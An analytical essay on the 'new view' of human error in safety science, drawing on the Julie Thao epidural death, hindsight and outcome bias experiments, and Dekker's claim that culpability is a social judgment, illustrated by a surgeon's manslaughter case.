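# The New View of Human Error and the Claim That Culpability Is a Social Judgment

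## The old view and the new view of human error

Investigators, courts and newspapers attribute accidents in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other hazardous work to human error more often than to any other cause. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, puts the usual estimates at between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. Since the 1940s, researchers in safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, have disputed what such figures mean. On the old view, human error causes accidents in otherwise safe systems. On the new view, it is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, and an inquiry should start from it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, is the new view's best-known advocate. He goes further than most of his predecessors by treating "error" as a label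 that people attach to an action once it has gone wrong.

### One death, told twice

On July 5, 2006, at St. Mary's Hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, a nurse named Julie Thao connected a bag of epidural painkiller to the intravenous line of a sixteen-year-old who had come in to give birth. The patient should have received penicillin for a strep infection. Epidural medication is meant to be given near the spine, and within minutes of the drug entering her vein, she had a seizure and her heart and lungs failed. Her son survived after doctors delivered him by emergency caesarean section, but she died.

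The case can be told as a story about Thao alone. The Wisconsin Board of Nursing set out the facts in a December 2006 order, which the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing published and whose terms Thao accepted. She took the epidural bag from a dispensing machine although no doctor had ordered it. She never fastened the identification band to the patient's wrist. She did not scan the bar codes on the band, the bag and her own card, though scanning them would have shown her that the drug was an epidural and that no order for it existed. She did not read the bag's bright pink label, which was about three inches square. The state Department of Justice charged her with a felony, neglect of a patient causing great bodily harm. Wahlberg and Treleven's *Nurse Is Charged in Death of Patient* (2006) quotes the department's spokesman as saying the circumstances went "well beyond a simple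 mistake". In December she pleaded no contest to two misdemeanors, which The Truth About Nursing's *Support group for nurses involved in serious errors* (2007) identifies as unlawfully obtaining and dispensing a prescription drug. The prosecutors dropped the felony charge. According to the trade report *Nurse charged with felony in fatal medical error*, she received three years' probation, the hospital fired her, and she said at her plea that everything was her fault.

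The same death can also be described in terms of conditions on the maternity unit. Thao had worked sixteen hours the day before, until midnight, and slept at the hospital because her next shift began at seven. *Nurse's License Suspended* (Wahlberg, 2006) reports that the hospital's rules allowed this. The bar-code system on her unit was three weeks old. *Shaping systems for better behavioral choices* (Smetzer, Baker and Byrne, 2010) presents the hospital's root cause analysis, an inquiry that works back from an event to the conditions behind it. The paper reports that some nurses had no training on the scanners and that workarounds were routine, although the Board's order records that the unit's staff were trained before the system came into use. *We Have Newton on a Retainer* (Dekker, 2010) cites the analysis's finding that nurses across the unit scanned only about half of the medications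 they gave.

Other habits of the unit also mattered. Patient Safety Solutions' *RCA* (2010), a summary of the analysis, explains that nurses normally put the wristband on only after the mother had reached the birthing suite. They brought epidural bags in early, partly because anaesthetists had complained that patients weren't ready. The penicillin and epidural bags were both clear plastic, the same size and shape, and fitted the same tubing. A colleague had put the penicillin on the counter where the epidural already lay.

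Similar mix-ups at other hospitals favour this second account, because firing one nurse in Madison could not have prevented them. NursingCenter's *Confusion between Epidural Analgesia and Intravenous Antibiotics* (2019) counts fifteen reported mix-ups of this kind in labour wards over twenty years, five of them fatal. *Mix-Ups Between Epidural Analgesia and IV Antibiotics in Labor and Delivery Units* (Cohen and Smetzer, 2019) describes two hospitals that reported one within weeks of each other, again with look-alike bags, overlooked labels and a scanning system that staff had not fully adopted.

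Still, both versions are open to question. Sources differ on why the epidural was in the room. According to the Board's order, Thao expected a doctor to order it, while Wahlberg and Treleven report that she told an investigator she had fetched it to show the patient what it looked like. Dekker writes in his editorial that she was "filling in an empty slot" on an understaffed ward, with a patient screaming in severe pain. The Board found that she had volunteered for the previous day's shifts, and it describes a frightened patient in the first stage of an induced labour, with no mention of screaming. Dekker discloses that he had come to know the nurse. A scanning rate of one half also means that nurses did scan half of the time.

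In *When is a Medical Error a Crime?*, the physician and patient-safety editor Bob Wachter (2007) sympathized with her and thought the prosecution was wrong. But after counting the safeguards she had bypassed, he judged her conduct closer to recklessness than to an ordinary shortcut. He based this judgment on a framework for just culture, an organization's system for learning from failures while still holding people accountable.

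### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason, whose *Human Error* (1990) gave the field much of its vocabulary, sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person does something else, usually because their attention is elsewhere. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person carries out a faulty plan as intended. All three are errors, in which nobody has decided to break a rule. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, usually without any wish to cause harm. Thao's actions that morning included most of these. Picking up the wrong bag was a slip. When the patient began to convulse, Thao took it for a reaction to penicillin, which was a mistake, though a reasonable inference from what she believed she had hung. She ran the infusion at 250 millilitres an hour instead of the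 180 the pharmacy recommended, because penicillin stings and she wanted the stinging to end sooner. That was a violation if a recommendation counts as a rule. The missing wristband could be a lapse or, given the habits of the unit, a violation, and the Board's findings don't establish which.

### From the cockpit to *Behind Human Error*

The new view is usually traced to studies of aircraft controls. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, investigated the Boeing B-17, which crash-landed unusually often. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and adjacent, and busy pilots were retracting the gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other. Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones took the work further in 1947 and put "pilot error" in quotation marks. They reported that practically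 all pilots sometimes made errors with the controls, whatever their experience or skill. Most of the argument rests on this finding, because the errors were concentrated on particular levers rather than among a few careless men. Read and colleagues report that errors of this kind virtually disappeared after the redesigns.

From such cases and Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s on the limits of human reasoning, later researchers drew the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. An investigator who applies it asks why an action looked sensible to the person who took it. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, applies it to the ValuJet airliner that crashed after leaving Miami when oxygen generators in its hold caught fire, killing 110 people. Maintenance workers had loaded the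 generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. Dekker points out that the work card required hurried mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to tell "expired" canisters from "expended" ones, and that there were no caps in Miami to fit. The workers did fail to fit the caps, but that failure explains almost nothing by itself.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant brought engineers, psychologists and regulators together to study human error. A maintenance error had left the emergency water supply unavailable before the accident began. At one of the conferences that followed, in 1983, David Woods asked his colleagues to look behind "human error" to the designs that induce it, while Erik Hollnagel doubted that human error existed as a phenomenon.

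Eleven years later, *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) brought the argument together. It examined surveys that blamed people for 70 to 75 per cent of incidents in anaesthesia. Blaming a person in this way implies that what they did just before the incident was plainly flawed and that it led directly to the bad result. Woods and colleagues thought both claims were usually too strong. Accidents need several failures to coincide, and some of those lie dormant in the system long beforehand. Good decisions can also end badly, and poor ones can do no harm. *Behind Human Error* also adopted Reason's terms "sharp end" and "blunt end" for the two ends of an organization. Pilots, nurses and plant operators work at the sharp end, in contact with the hazard. Managers, designers, regulators and insurers work at the blunt end and determine the time, tools and rules available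 to people at the sharp end.

Their favourite precedent dates from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later compared observers and found wide differences among them all. The method of the day required them to combine what they saw through a telescope with what they heard from a clock. Dismissing Kinnebrook did nothing to fix this problem, which better instruments and methods later solved.

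### The two views side by side

Dekker set out the contrast as two lists of claims, which reduce to this:

| | Old view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| What error is | The cause of many accidents | A symptom of trouble deeper inside the system |
| How safe the system is | Basically safe; unreliable people are the chief threat | Not safe in itself; people create safety while juggling goals that conflict |
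| Where error comes from | The inherent unreliability of people | Features of people's tools, tasks and surroundings |
| How to make progress | Selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline | Understanding those features and changing them |

Institutions often reconcile the two views, or at least mix them, though Dekker calls them almost totally irreconcilable. The Board suspended Thao's licence for nine months, which is discipline in line with the old view. It also barred her from working more than twelve hours in any twenty-four for two years afterwards, and ordered her to study and then teach "the roles of individuals and systems" in preventing medication errors. Dekker could answer that the limit on hours applied only to her, and that every other nurse in Wisconsin remained as free to work double shifts as before.

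Sources differ on where the "new view" came from and what it includes. Le Coze (2022), in *The ‘new view’ of human error*, traces it to cognitive systems engineering, the school of Jens Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods, which studied people and machines as a single working unit and differed from Reason's approach. On his account, Dekker turned that school's ideas into the "new view" in the early 2000s and soon afterwards attacked Reason's legacy more radically than his predecessors had. Yet Dekker names Reason among those who had already drawn the contrast between old and new, and Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) list Reason as one of the new view's sources. Reason therefore appears as a founder in some texts and an opponent in others. Le Coze counts three separate research programmes that grew from the same school, and three versions of the new view in Dekker's own work. Read and colleagues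 group Dekker's contrast with Hollnagel's later contrast between studying what goes wrong and studying how work usually goes right, and note that the field has not agreed whether these changes are a revolution or a gradual shift in thinking. They worry that mixed messages about whether "human error" is a valid idea damage the discipline's standing with courts and the press.

### Three theses under one name

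Much of the confusion comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

Woods and colleagues say, in nearly these words, that error is a symptom and not a cause, and Dekker builds the new view on that claim. Taken literally, it is false, because most events are both effects and causes. The wrong bag killed the patient, and the mix-up had causes of its own. But Woods and colleagues defend the claim as the more useful way for a designer to look at error. Read that way, it is advice about when to stop asking why, and it has good support, including Chapanis's levers and the epidural mix-ups that recurred in other hospitals.

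*Error is a judgment made in hindsight.* Woods and colleagues hold this too. Reviewers seldom call an action an error until something has gone wrong or nearly has, and by then knowing the outcome influences their judgment. Woods and colleagues do not conclude that all such judgments are equally good. They argue that whoever calls an action erroneous must name the standard, which might be a formal model of the task, the written procedure, or what similar practitioners would have done in the same position. Thao's failure to scan clearly departed from the hospital's procedure but was ordinary practice in her unit. The scanning figure does not show whether her colleagues also hung bags without reading them, and the charge that she failed to read the bag is much harder to dismiss.

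In 1983 Hollnagel doubted that error is a real category, and Dekker comes close to asserting that it isn't. Dekker writes of human error "if there were such a thing" and calls counting errors in databases arbitrary and ultimately meaningless. Woods and colleagues don't go that far. They say "human error" is not a well defined category and thank Hollnagel for the reminder that it is only a label, but they still use his substitute, "erroneous action", for an action that fails to produce the expected result or produces an unwanted one. Read and colleagues consider the concept central to their discipline and still unresolved, and they want the field to move on from individual errors to the failures of whole systems.

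Denying that human error is a category is hard to reconcile with the claim that error is a symptom, since a symptom has to exist before anyone can trace it to a disease. Fitts and Jones could connect errors with cockpit controls only because they had collected errors and compared them. Similarly, the case against blaming one nurse depends on counting the fifteen epidural mix-ups. Dekker can reply that he objects to tallying actions out of context under headings such as "poor decision", not to recording that people keep confusing two bags. That is a fair complaint about databases, but it concedes that there is something to record.

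## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of a decision

Psychologists have experimentally tested the claim that error is a judgment made in hindsight. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook use these experiments to explain why reviewers so often settle on the person closest to an accident. The experiments concern two biases that safety writers tend to treat as one, and Woods and Cook say they use "hindsight bias" for both.

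Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew. Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, because people can estimate the outcome's probability correctly and still judge the decision by its result.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can occur separately. Suppose a surgeon performs a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients, and the patient dies. One reviewer knows and accepts the 8 per cent figure but rates the decision lower because the patient died, which is outcome bias alone. Another reviewer, who has never seen the figure, shows hindsight bias when he puts the risk at 25 per cent, though he would have said 8 if the patient had lived. He shows no outcome bias, because he still rates the decision as sound given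 that the patient was getting steadily worse without surgery. In a real inquiry the two biases can add up, since an inflated risk estimate makes the decision look worse and the death then counts against it again.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic demonstration in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage concerned the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. Fischhoff did not tell some students how the war ended. He told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three of those groups received false information.

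Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. The probability given to a Gurka victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed the Gurkas had won. In all 24 comparisons across the passages and groups, students gave a higher probability to the outcome they had heard about, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Belief about the outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. They considered the remark that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses" much more relevant if they thought the British had won.

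A higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows what chance the Gurkas really had, and Fischhoff conceded that people may learn something from a result about the forces behind it. His two follow-up experiments are better evidence of error because they had a right answer, which was what uninformed students said. In one, he asked 80 students who had heard an outcome to respond as they would have without hearing it, and they still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students had. In the other, he asked students to predict the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, and those who knew an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. An investigator who sincerely tries to ignore the outcome will probably succeed only to a small extent.

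Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. (d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and neither did Seda and colleagues (2025) in a preregistered study, one whose plan was fixed before data collection. Seda and colleagues concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Both studies that found no difference also examined depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of each other.

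The evidence for hindsight bias goes well beyond one experiment. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* cites meta-analyses from 1991 and 2004, and reports preregistered experiments that found the bias with quite different stories. It seems safer to doubt that Fischhoff's passages always produce the bias than to doubt that it exists.

### The same decision with a different ending

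Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked participants to judge decisions, which Fischhoff's studies had not done. They told participants the odds, to test whether results affect judgments of a decision even when the odds are not in dispute. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case, on which the surgeon example above is based, was a bypass operation with an 8 per cent death rate. Students gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

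Baron and Hershey used gambles to address the objection that the students might have suspected the physician of knowing more than was in the description. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

In another experiment, students taking Baron's course on decision making read about a fellow student who drew a card from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. Red cards won money. Switching made sense after a losing card, which was slight evidence that the deck was bad, but a winning card was a reason to stay. The loser was therefore the better decision maker. Yet of the 29 students who read about a loser, 12 became less willing to let that person choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who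 read about a winner, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

Baron and Hershey asked eight people from the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, although they had shown the bias, and one was unsure. But in 46 per cent of the matched pairs in that experiment, participants rated the decision the same whether it ended well or badly. The experiment's small sample no longer matters much, because Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each participant saw only one ending, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

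Safety writers like to cite *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) because it tested practising doctors rather than undergraduates. Caplan and colleagues took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient, and wrote a second version of each that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

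These are large shifts among people whose opinions decide malpractice suits and hospital reviews, but severity had a significant effect in only 15 of the 21 pairs. Woods and Cook overstate the result when they report that the judges "consistently" rated care with bad outcomes as substandard and the same care with neutral outcomes as up to standard. The study also had no neutral outcomes, since every patient had suffered an injury.

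### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Someone who knows little about how a job was done can reasonably learn something from how it turned out. Suppose that 10 per cent of a hospital's staff are careless, and that careless work causes harm 5 per cent of the time and careful work 1 per cent. In 1,000 pieces of work, spread evenly over the staff, careless people do 100 and cause 5 harms, while careful people do 900 and cause 9. A manager who hears of one of these 14 harms, and knows nothing else, should put the chance that a careless person was responsible at 5 in 14. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

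P(careless | harm) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 0.36

So the harm raises the probability of carelessness from 10 to about 36 per cent. Ignoring the harm would be a mistake, but treating it as proof of carelessness would be a worse one, because careful people cause nearly two-thirds of the harm in this hospital. The manager learns almost nothing from a job that ends well, since it lowers the probability only from 10 to 9.6 per cent. A second harm by the same person would raise the probability to about 74 per cent, provided the two events were independent and the person had not been given more dangerous work.

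Now suppose the manager has a complete record of what the person knew and did. Carelessness can affect the patient only through that conduct, and the manager can already see it. The outcome then adds nothing:

P(careless | conduct, harm) = P(careless | conduct)

Baron and Hershey built their experiments around this second case, so they could call the effect a bias. Caplan and colleagues' study falls between the two, because a case summary always leaves something out and a reviewer may suspect that a permanent injury reflects a lapse the summary omits. That suspicion might justify part of the shift, but not a judgment that the care as described was worse.

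Most inquiries have good evidence about some of the conduct and poor evidence about the rest. The Wisconsin Board of Nursing did not need to know what happened to Julie Thao's patient to establish that Thao had not scanned the epidural bag. It is harder to establish how obvious the danger should have seemed to Thao that morning, and the patient's death could easily have influenced the board's judgment on that question.

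### How much of the effect runs through foreseeability

Philosophers call a version of this problem moral luck. People seem to blame a driver who kills a child more than an equally careful driver who encounters no child, though most also believe people are responsible only for what they control. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, asked whether people really hold both beliefs. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old standing beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns.

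Kneer and Machery gave some participants one version and others both. Kneer and Skoczeń later did the same with a story about a farmer whose workers sleep near a river. She spends money meant for flood protection on their kitchens, and then either the river stays low or a downpour that nobody saw coming kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the size of the outcome effect in each design and the share of people shown both versions who rated the two agents the same.

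| Study and judgment | Each person sees one ending (d) | Each person sees both (d) | Same rating for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Machery, wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Kneer and Machery, blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Kneer and Machery, punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, blame | 0.70 | 0.49 | over 60% |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 | 49% |

Most people who compare the two mothers decide that they deserve equal blame. A minority still blames the unlucky one more, so the effect on blame shrinks but does not vanish. People who saw both stories were much more willing to punish the two agents differently than to blame them differently, so they evidently felt free to distinguish them when they thought it was right. This counts against the objection that they assigned equal blame merely to look consistent.

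To find out where the effect comes from, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people about the mother's state of mind and the chance of an accident. Each person saw only one version of the story. Those who read about the drowning put the chance at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent among those who read the happy ending. Both figures are surely far too high for five minutes beside a bath, so only the difference between them means much. Those who read about the drowning also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story, judged foreseeability and negligence accounted for most of the effect on blame, and the remainder was not statistically significant. However, about two-thirds of the effect on punishment remained after accounting for those judgments.

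Other researchers have found much the same division. *They should have known better*, a study of judgments about a driver, found that the outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame, mostly by changing how negligent participants thought the driver was. Participants punished heavily when the driver was negligent and the result was bad, and seldom otherwise. Nobes et al. (2023) report a similar pattern for accidents and leave open whether hindsight bias or a more rational updating of judgments explains it better. Some philosophers favour the rational explanation, including Brian Hedden, whose 2019 paper is titled *Hindsight bias is not a bias*. Kneer and Skoczeń's comparison counts against that explanation for these stories. About 80 per cent of the people who saw both farmers gave the flood the same probability in each case, counting answers within five points as the same because the on-screen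 slider was hard to set exactly. If they had thought the flood was evidence of a higher risk, they should have given different answers.

### The wish to blame

The social psychologist Mark Alicke proposed in 2000 that people often blame first and then judge the evidence to fit, rather than misjudging a probability and reasoning correctly from it to negligence and blame, as in the account so far. In his culpable control model, blame ordinarily depends on whether the person intended or foresaw the harm and whether their action caused it. But a bad outcome, or a dislike of the person, produces an immediate negative reaction, and observers then interpret the evidence to support that reaction, exaggerating the person's intent and causal role and playing down other causes. If Alicke is right, an investigator who finds that a mechanic caused a crash and should have seen it coming may have reached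 those findings because he already blamed the mechanic.

The hindsight experiments limit how much this model can explain. Fischhoff's students overrated the probability of a British victory in Nepal even though they had no obvious reason to blame anyone for it. Kneer and Machery's results also fit poorly with a strong version of the model. Participants who read about the drowning agreed no more strongly that the mother knew an accident would happen than those who read about the lucky mother (an average of 2.22 against 2.25 on a seven-point scale). A general wish to condemn her should have raised that figure as well.

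Alicke's defenders can reply that the story rules out the mother knowing her son would drown, which would make her a murderer, whereas "should have known" is vague enough for participants who want to blame her to apply it. Kneer and Machery also asked for the moral verdict before asking about probability, so participants could have adjusted the probability to fit their verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń put the probability questions first and still found that probability accounted for much of the effect. This weakens the second objection, though someone who has just read about a drowned family may have started blaming before reaching any question. Statistical analysis of the answers cannot settle which judgment came first. Each probably influences the other, and the wish to blame is likely to matter more in a courtroom with a grieving family present than in an online survey.

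### Reducing the bias

Warning people about the effect of knowing the outcome does little to reduce it. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome removed only a small part of the effect, and Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the confusion is not enough to eliminate it. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three other methods. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending produced no significant reduction. Having them imagine a different ending helped somewhat. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best. Courts can do this and sometimes already do, but the expert usually knows the outcome too and needs data from before the accident to avoid the same bias.

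PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends a simpler remedy for classifying diagnostic mistakes, which is to have an independent panel assess the process of care without being told the outcome. This is practical for X-rays and case files, but it won't work for a death that has been in the newspapers. An organization could still mix such a case with similar ones that ended harmlessly and ask reviewers to rate the conduct in all of them. Their task would then be closer to the side-by-side comparison, in which most people blame the lucky and the unlucky alike.

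### Bias needs a standard

Woods and Cook expect accident reviewers to judge an action more harshly after a bad outcome than after a good one, and to overestimate what the people involved knew. The evidence for harsher judgment is strong, but the evidence for overestimation is mixed. Fischhoff's students did credit others with too much foresight, while Kneer and Machery's participants thought only that the unlucky mother *should* have known more. A reviewer can accept that a nurse or pilot did not see the danger and still find them negligent. Reconstructing what they actually knew, as the principle of local rationality requires, will not by itself change that finding.

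The biases do not favour the new view over the old. Henriksen and Kaplan warn in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning* that inquiries anchored to the outcome may miss why people's actions made sense at the time, and new-view writers agree. But a commentary printed alongside Fischhoff's paper points out that people who look for hazards in the system instead of errors are vulnerable to the biases too. Two look-alike bags on a counter seem an obvious trap once someone has confused them, but many other pairs of similar objects lay on the same counters for years without causing harm. An investigator who blames the hospital's managers for missing the trap may therefore be making the same mistake as one who blames the nurse.

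These experiments give less support than they may seem to for Dekker's more radical claim that error is only a label people attach afterwards, because each relied on a standard by which a judgment could be wrong. Fischhoff compared people's guesses about what uninformed students would say with what such students had said. Baron and Hershey fixed the odds, so that a decision was equally good whether the patient died or was cured. Caplan and colleagues could detect a distortion only because the care in each pair of cases was the same. Showing that outcomes distort judgments of the quality of care therefore requires assuming that care has a quality people can misjudge. If it had none, the anaesthesiologists who changed their ratings would have been inconsistent but could not have been mistaken.

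Dekker's defenders could reply that some of these standards are themselves social. Kneer and Skoczeń judge what people say in haste against what most people say on reflection, with both cases before them, and do not claim to have measured blameworthiness. The reply is reasonable for blame, because agreement on reflection is still agreement among people. It does not work for foreseeability, because how likely the danger was, given what someone knew at the time, does not depend on what reviewers later agree about it. Knowing the outcome seems to affect blame mostly by changing reviewers' estimates of that likelihood.

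## The argument that culpability is a social judgment

Even if a review panel ignored the outcome, it would still have to decide whether a nurse or pilot deserved blame. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that no fact about the act itself could settle this. Culpability, he writes, "does not inhere in the act", and people produce it afterwards when they choose one description of what happened over the others.

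His target is the guidance on just culture in aviation and health care. All of it, he says, tells organizations to draw a clear culpability line, the boundary between conduct they excuse and conduct they punish, and some of it comes with a decision tree for sorting cases. Dekker thinks this leaves the hardest part undone. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The same harmful act fits several descriptions, and more than one of them can be true.
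2. To settle on the description that makes the act culpable, someone has to judge what the person intended, what standard applied and whether the care was reasonable. Having a definition does not spare them this.
3. People make those judgments after the event, from a particular position and for a purpose.
4. Culpability therefore does not inhere in the act.
5. So it matters more who draws the line than where the line lies.

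Step 4 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an act is neither culpable nor innocent until somebody judges it, so no verdict can be mistaken. On the weak reading, the facts rule out some verdicts but often leave more than one open. The weak reading is a useful warning to anyone writing a disciplinary policy. The strong reading would make wrongful blame impossible, which is a problem for a writer who has spent much of his career objecting to it.

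### One surgeon, seven descriptions

Dekker's main example is a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or immediately after his operations. A professional college found serious deficiencies in his work and concluded that he had managed seven cases incompetently. Its report reached the police, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter.

Dekker offers six descriptions of what went wrong besides crime. Perhaps New Zealand had poor procedures for settling in doctors from abroad, or nobody managed the cultural differences such doctors meet. Perhaps the profession was careless about whom it admitted, or should have tested surgeons regularly, as airlines test their pilots every six months. The hospital lacked quality control, and the surgeon testified that he had medical students to help him operate instead of regular junior staff. The last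 description is political and concerns how money and oversight reach hospitals outside the capital. Dekker thinks someone could argue compellingly for each, and each suggests a different remedy.

All six descriptions could be true together, which limits what the example proves. The surgeon may have had only students to help him and also have operated badly. Some of the descriptions even presuppose that he did, since a regular skills test would have helped only if he lacked skill. The descriptions differ far more about what to do next than about what happened in the operating theatre.

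Once someone has chosen a question about an accident, some true descriptions of the accident bear on that question and others don't. A family asking whether the surgeon took reasonable care will learn something from a description of the staffing, because staffing affects how well any surgeon could have operated there. They will learn almost nothing from a theory of regional funding, though a health minister might find it the most useful description. Dekker is right that somebody has to choose the question, and that police and hospital planners will choose differently.

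He does not name the surgeon, but the details fit Keith Ramstead, who operated on three patients in Christchurch in 1991 and 1992. This Is Lancashire's *Doctor denies manslaughter* reports the allegation that Ramstead caused their deaths by failing to use reasonable knowledge, skill and care. According to *Judge's Private Discussion with Jury Foreman* (1999), a law journal note on the case, the jurors deliberated for 24 hours over three days, then proposed to acquit him on two counts and convict him on the third. They wrote in a second note to the judge that he had breached due care, skill and knowledge in all the cases, but that they "were unable to establish those failures as an essential cause".

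The judge saw the foreman privately, took the verdicts in open court, and only then told the lawyers about the second note, which he thought inconsistent with a conviction. After hearing argument, he decided that the note could refer only to the two acquittals and let the conviction stand. In December 1998 the Privy Council in London held on final appeal that his handling of this was a material irregularity, according to a summary of *Ramstead v The Queen*. Post Online's *Families to sue surgeon over pensioner's death* reports that four New Zealand families sought £600,000 from Ramstead after he was cleared of manslaughter.

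This history gives Dekker some support. A professional college, a jury, an appeal court and four families all considered the same surgeon's work, and each wanted something different from it. The appeal was decided on a judge's conversation with a foreman, not on the surgery. But the jurors separated two questions that talk of "descriptions" tends to blur. They agreed that the care fell short, but they could not tell whether the shortfall killed the patients. A different vocabulary would not have helped them answer the second question, because they lacked evidence about what better surgery would have achieved.

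### Questions that lead to more questions

Dekker examines three questions typical of decision trees to show that judgment is unavoidable. The first is whether the person intended the action and its consequences. He says that few people in hazardous work intend harm, but prosecutors charge them anyway, and he also asks who gets to prove intent and with what expertise. The second is whether the person knowingly violated a safe procedure. Workers have to adapt written procedures to situations their writers did not foresee, and calling the adaptation a violation already implies that the worker was wrong and the rule right. The third is about deficiencies in training or selection, and what is deficient from one angle may be above the industry's standard from another.

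Dekker treats the definition of negligence in the same way. The Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group, defined it as conduct below the standard the community requires as normal. Under this definition, a negligent person fails to use the skill reasonably expected of somebody doing that job, and so causes harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Dekker asks what the normal standard is, how far below it conduct must fall to count as negligent, what is reasonable or prudent, and whether the action really caused the harm. *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012), a review of the second edition of Dekker's book on just culture, quotes his complaint that the definition leaves the reader with "a larger number of equally intractable problems".

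Some of these questions are harder to settle than others. Whether an action caused a death is a factual matter, however hard to prove. An investigator can also find out what is normal in a trade by counting, as the hospital did with bar-code scanning on Julie Thao's unit. Dekker's point is strongest on the question of what is reasonable, because no survey can answer it. A whole ward can fall into a careless habit, and somebody then has to decide whether to judge one nurse by the habit or by the rule.

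English law has the same difficulty. A health worker commits manslaughter there only if the negligence was "gross", and Griffiths (2026), in *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter*, calls this part of the test vague and circular. In effect, judges tell jurors to convict if they believe a crime has taken place. This closely fits Dekker's argument that culpability is a social judgment.

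The courts have since tightened the definition of the offence. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a patient's eyes and missed signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. He died of it five months later. A jury convicted her, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the breach of duty must carry a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable at the time, and that hindsight is irrelevant. In another case the court required conduct that was truly exceptionally bad, not just a very serious mistake. Griffiths still considers the offence problematic. Jurors still have to decide what is exceptional, but they have less room than before, which suggests that a definition can narrow the range of judgment without eliminating it.

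A vague boundary also has clear cases on both sides. Nobody can name the speed at which driving past a school becomes reckless, but 15 kilometres an hour is not reckless and 150 is. Griffiths studied 192 medical manslaughter investigations, all those known to have reached the Crown Prosecution Service between 2007 and early 2018. Some involved a clinician making an inadvertent error under pressure, the kind of case that dominates the academic debate. Many others showed high levels of what she calls advertent fault, where the person was aware of the risk. These often came from prisons, care homes and mental health settings, and involved the neglect and abuse of vulnerable people.

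Her evidence is limited because she had to collect the details of most cases from press reports, inquests and public inquiries, and for 47 she found only the suspect's occupation. Every case had also looked bad enough for somebody to involve the police, so the collection cannot show what share of ordinary errors are clear either way. Dekker could add that organizations need help with the disputed cases in the middle, not with abuse. That is a good reason to care who decides the disputed cases, but it doesn't make the clear ones unclear.

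### Judgments come afterwards, but the facts do not

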